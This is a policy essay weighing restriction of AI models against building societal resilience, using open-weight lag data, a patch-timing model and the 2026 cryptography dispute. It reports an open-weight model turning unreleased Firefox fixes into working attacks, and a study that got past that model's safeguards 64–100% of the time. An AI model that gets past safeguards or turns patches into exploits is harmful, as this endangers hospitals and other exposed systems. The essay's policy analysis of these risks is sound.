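In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who see AI as a "normal technology", oppose most strict controls. In their view, an intervention is more "extraordinary" if it responds to predicted rather than demonstrated harm, if it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or if officials bypass the normal democratic process. They argue that the more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. They consider chip export controls modest, and they accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time. They worry most about a system in which companies need permission for each new model.

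They use nuclear weapons to show how much strict control requires. Limiting the spread of these weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was feasible because enriched uranium is hard to make. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because its basic methods are well known and rivals can match the best models within months. A government determined to stop the spread of AI would have to restrict open-weight models and then ordinary paid access, and might demand similar powers over the next technology.

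This comparison understates the importance of chips. Developers need huge numbers of them to train a leading model, and few companies can make them. But anyone can copy a trained model at almost no cost, whereas a bomb's design is useless without scarce uranium. Chip controls are therefore much better at delaying the development of a dangerous model than at limiting its spread afterwards.

Their other main comparison is with encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed built-in access for officials, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later government decisions removed most of these limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This history is a good warning about the harm that restricting a useful technology can do. But encryption mainly protects its users, while a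 model that can break into networks can also do direct damage.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience because it works wherever an attack comes from. Defenders dealt with early internet worms by rewarding people who reported flaws, improving software and installing patches faster, not by restricting who could use a computer. Automated tools that find flaws at a scale no person could match have been free for years and have become important for defence. The change was painful, and for a time teenagers could bring down major websites. Still, many separate defences are harder to defeat than a single control, which might fail if someone finds a cheaper way to train models.

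They argue that governments neglect resilience because ordinary policymaking is difficult. Protecting hospitals takes legislation, money, cooperation between agencies and action by thousands of local managers, and American procedures give many people a chance to block or delay the work. But a president can act alone against a few AI companies, and doing so is also satisfying because the burden falls on the companies that created the risk. The explanation is convincing, but it exposes a weakness in their proposal. If governments are too slow to protect hospitals, the hospitals will still be vulnerable when attackers get the models.

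### What resilience cannot do

Some harms can't be undone. A hospital can restore its records after an attack, but it can't revive a patient who died or make stolen data private again. An engineered pandemic could kill many people before even a good response took effect. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can block other steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. That is a good reason to introduce screening quickly, but until it works, withholding a model may be one of the few barriers available.

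Defenders also need time. In the summer of 2026, intelligence agencies warned that AI-driven attacks on advanced systems might be only months away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, more than 100 companies said there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences at hospitals, water plants and other essential services, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports.

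The fairness objection is harder to answer. Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage that resilience costs AI companies nothing, but someone still has to pay for it. Suppose a new model raises a clinic's expected losses by $30,000 a year, and better security that would prevent them costs $20,000. Buying the security makes sense, but it leaves the clinic $20,000 worse off because of a product that someone else sells. A government could cover the cost from taxes or charge AI developers for it. Charging developers would also give them a reason to consider the harm before releasing a model.

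### How much time a restriction buys

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones roughly limits how long companies can keep an ability from attackers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days. It had been 64 days when the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out a month earlier, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026.

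The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October, Lee and Barry estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on their index, was six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for public tests.

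Suppose defenders start repairs on the day they get a restricted model, and attackers get an equally capable one only when open-weight models catch up. Suppose also that defenders fix the same share of the remaining exposed systems each month, with an average delay of 12 months. The share they repair during a head start of *t* months is:

1 − e^(−t/12)

The table also shows what happens if they work faster.

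| Average repair delay | Repaired in three months | Repaired in seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 22% | 44% |
| 6 months | 39% | 69% |
| 3 months | 63% | 90% |

With a 12-month repair time, most systems are still exposed when the head start ends. Only the ratio of head start to repair time matters, so halving the repair time helps as much as doubling the head start.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If every organisation took exactly 12 months, neither head start would protect any of them. If defenders needed two months to get access and organise, a seven-month head start would shrink to five and the share would fall from 44% to 34%. Attackers may also steal a closed model or buy access to it before open-weight models catch up. The calculation also counts every system equally, though the slowest to repair often belong to hospitals and other essential services.

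Security fixes can even help attackers until users receive them. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 also ended much of the head start that model had given defenders. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time in simulated tests. They published the work for Anthropic, which has an interest in the comparison because it sells competing closed models.

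### The cryptography dispute

Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Governments and companies were already replacing some older cryptographic methods with "post-quantum" ones, designed to withstand future quantum computers, when AI began to find new weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two of them publicly in July because neither affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to learn to test ciphers, since the standards were changing anyway.

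Later discoveries concerned methods in use. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The NSA and two other government bodies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

The next day The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request to pause and adds that officials feared China might steal the work. But the NSA disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't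 slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies announced no pause, but they restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and promised safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also brought forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid but no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026).

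Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but not slower research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that ciphers become trusted by surviving open attempts to break them, and that no one can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

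Goldwasser's case is strongest if rivals are close behind, because a pause would leave defenders unaware of weaknesses that others will soon find. A pause makes more sense if American companies are far ahead but poorly protected against spies, since stealing their results could be a rival's quickest way to develop an attack. Open-weight models lag only slightly behind the best released models, which supports Goldwasser's case, but this lag doesn't measure how far ahead the unreleased models are.

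Spies can also record encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose a hospital will take three years to switch to new cryptography, and its messages stay sensitive for ten. If someone breaks the old method in five years, they can read all three years of recorded messages while they are still sensitive. A pause that delays the break by one year wouldn't prevent this, but completing the switch in one year would protect two-thirds of the messages. A pause would help more if an attacker might otherwise break the old method before the switch is complete and forge, for example, the digital signature on a software update.

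### When the two approaches work together

Restriction and resilience complement each other when defenders have a specific job to finish during the delay that restriction creates. In the head-start calculation, doubling a three-month head start or halving the 12-month repair delay raises the share of repaired systems from 22% to 39%. Doing both raises it to 63%, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined.

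Restricting AI models can also make it harder to strengthen society against misuse. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers to search for security flaws without sending patients' data to an AI company, but a ban on such models would remove that option. Safeguards that stop commercial models from attacking ciphers may also hinder outside cryptographers who want to test those ciphers. AI companies could reduce this problem by giving vetted independent researchers less restricted access.

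### How restriction can concentrate power

Vetted access lets a company decide who counts as a defender. A large bank may get the strongest model while a small hospital or a newspaper critical of the government has to wait. The company itself keeps full use of the model, and this exclusive access could help a small group seize power.

Licensing shifts some of this control to the government, which might favour loyal companies or punish others. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration has already rejected or pulled back several models. The article compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and says it is not entirely clear why officials keep it hidden. The NSA has the expertise to test such models, but it also spies on foreign communications and once kept the Windows flaw behind EternalBlue secret for five years. In the cryptography case it urged organisations to replace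 the weak methods, but outsiders can't tell whether it will do the same next time.

The government could publish its criteria for holding back a model, as it did in 2017 for keeping software flaws secret, and let companies appeal in court. It could also make each restriction expire after six months unless officials justify an extension to the legislature. For cyber abilities, six months would cover most of the head start that defenders can expect before open-weight models catch up.
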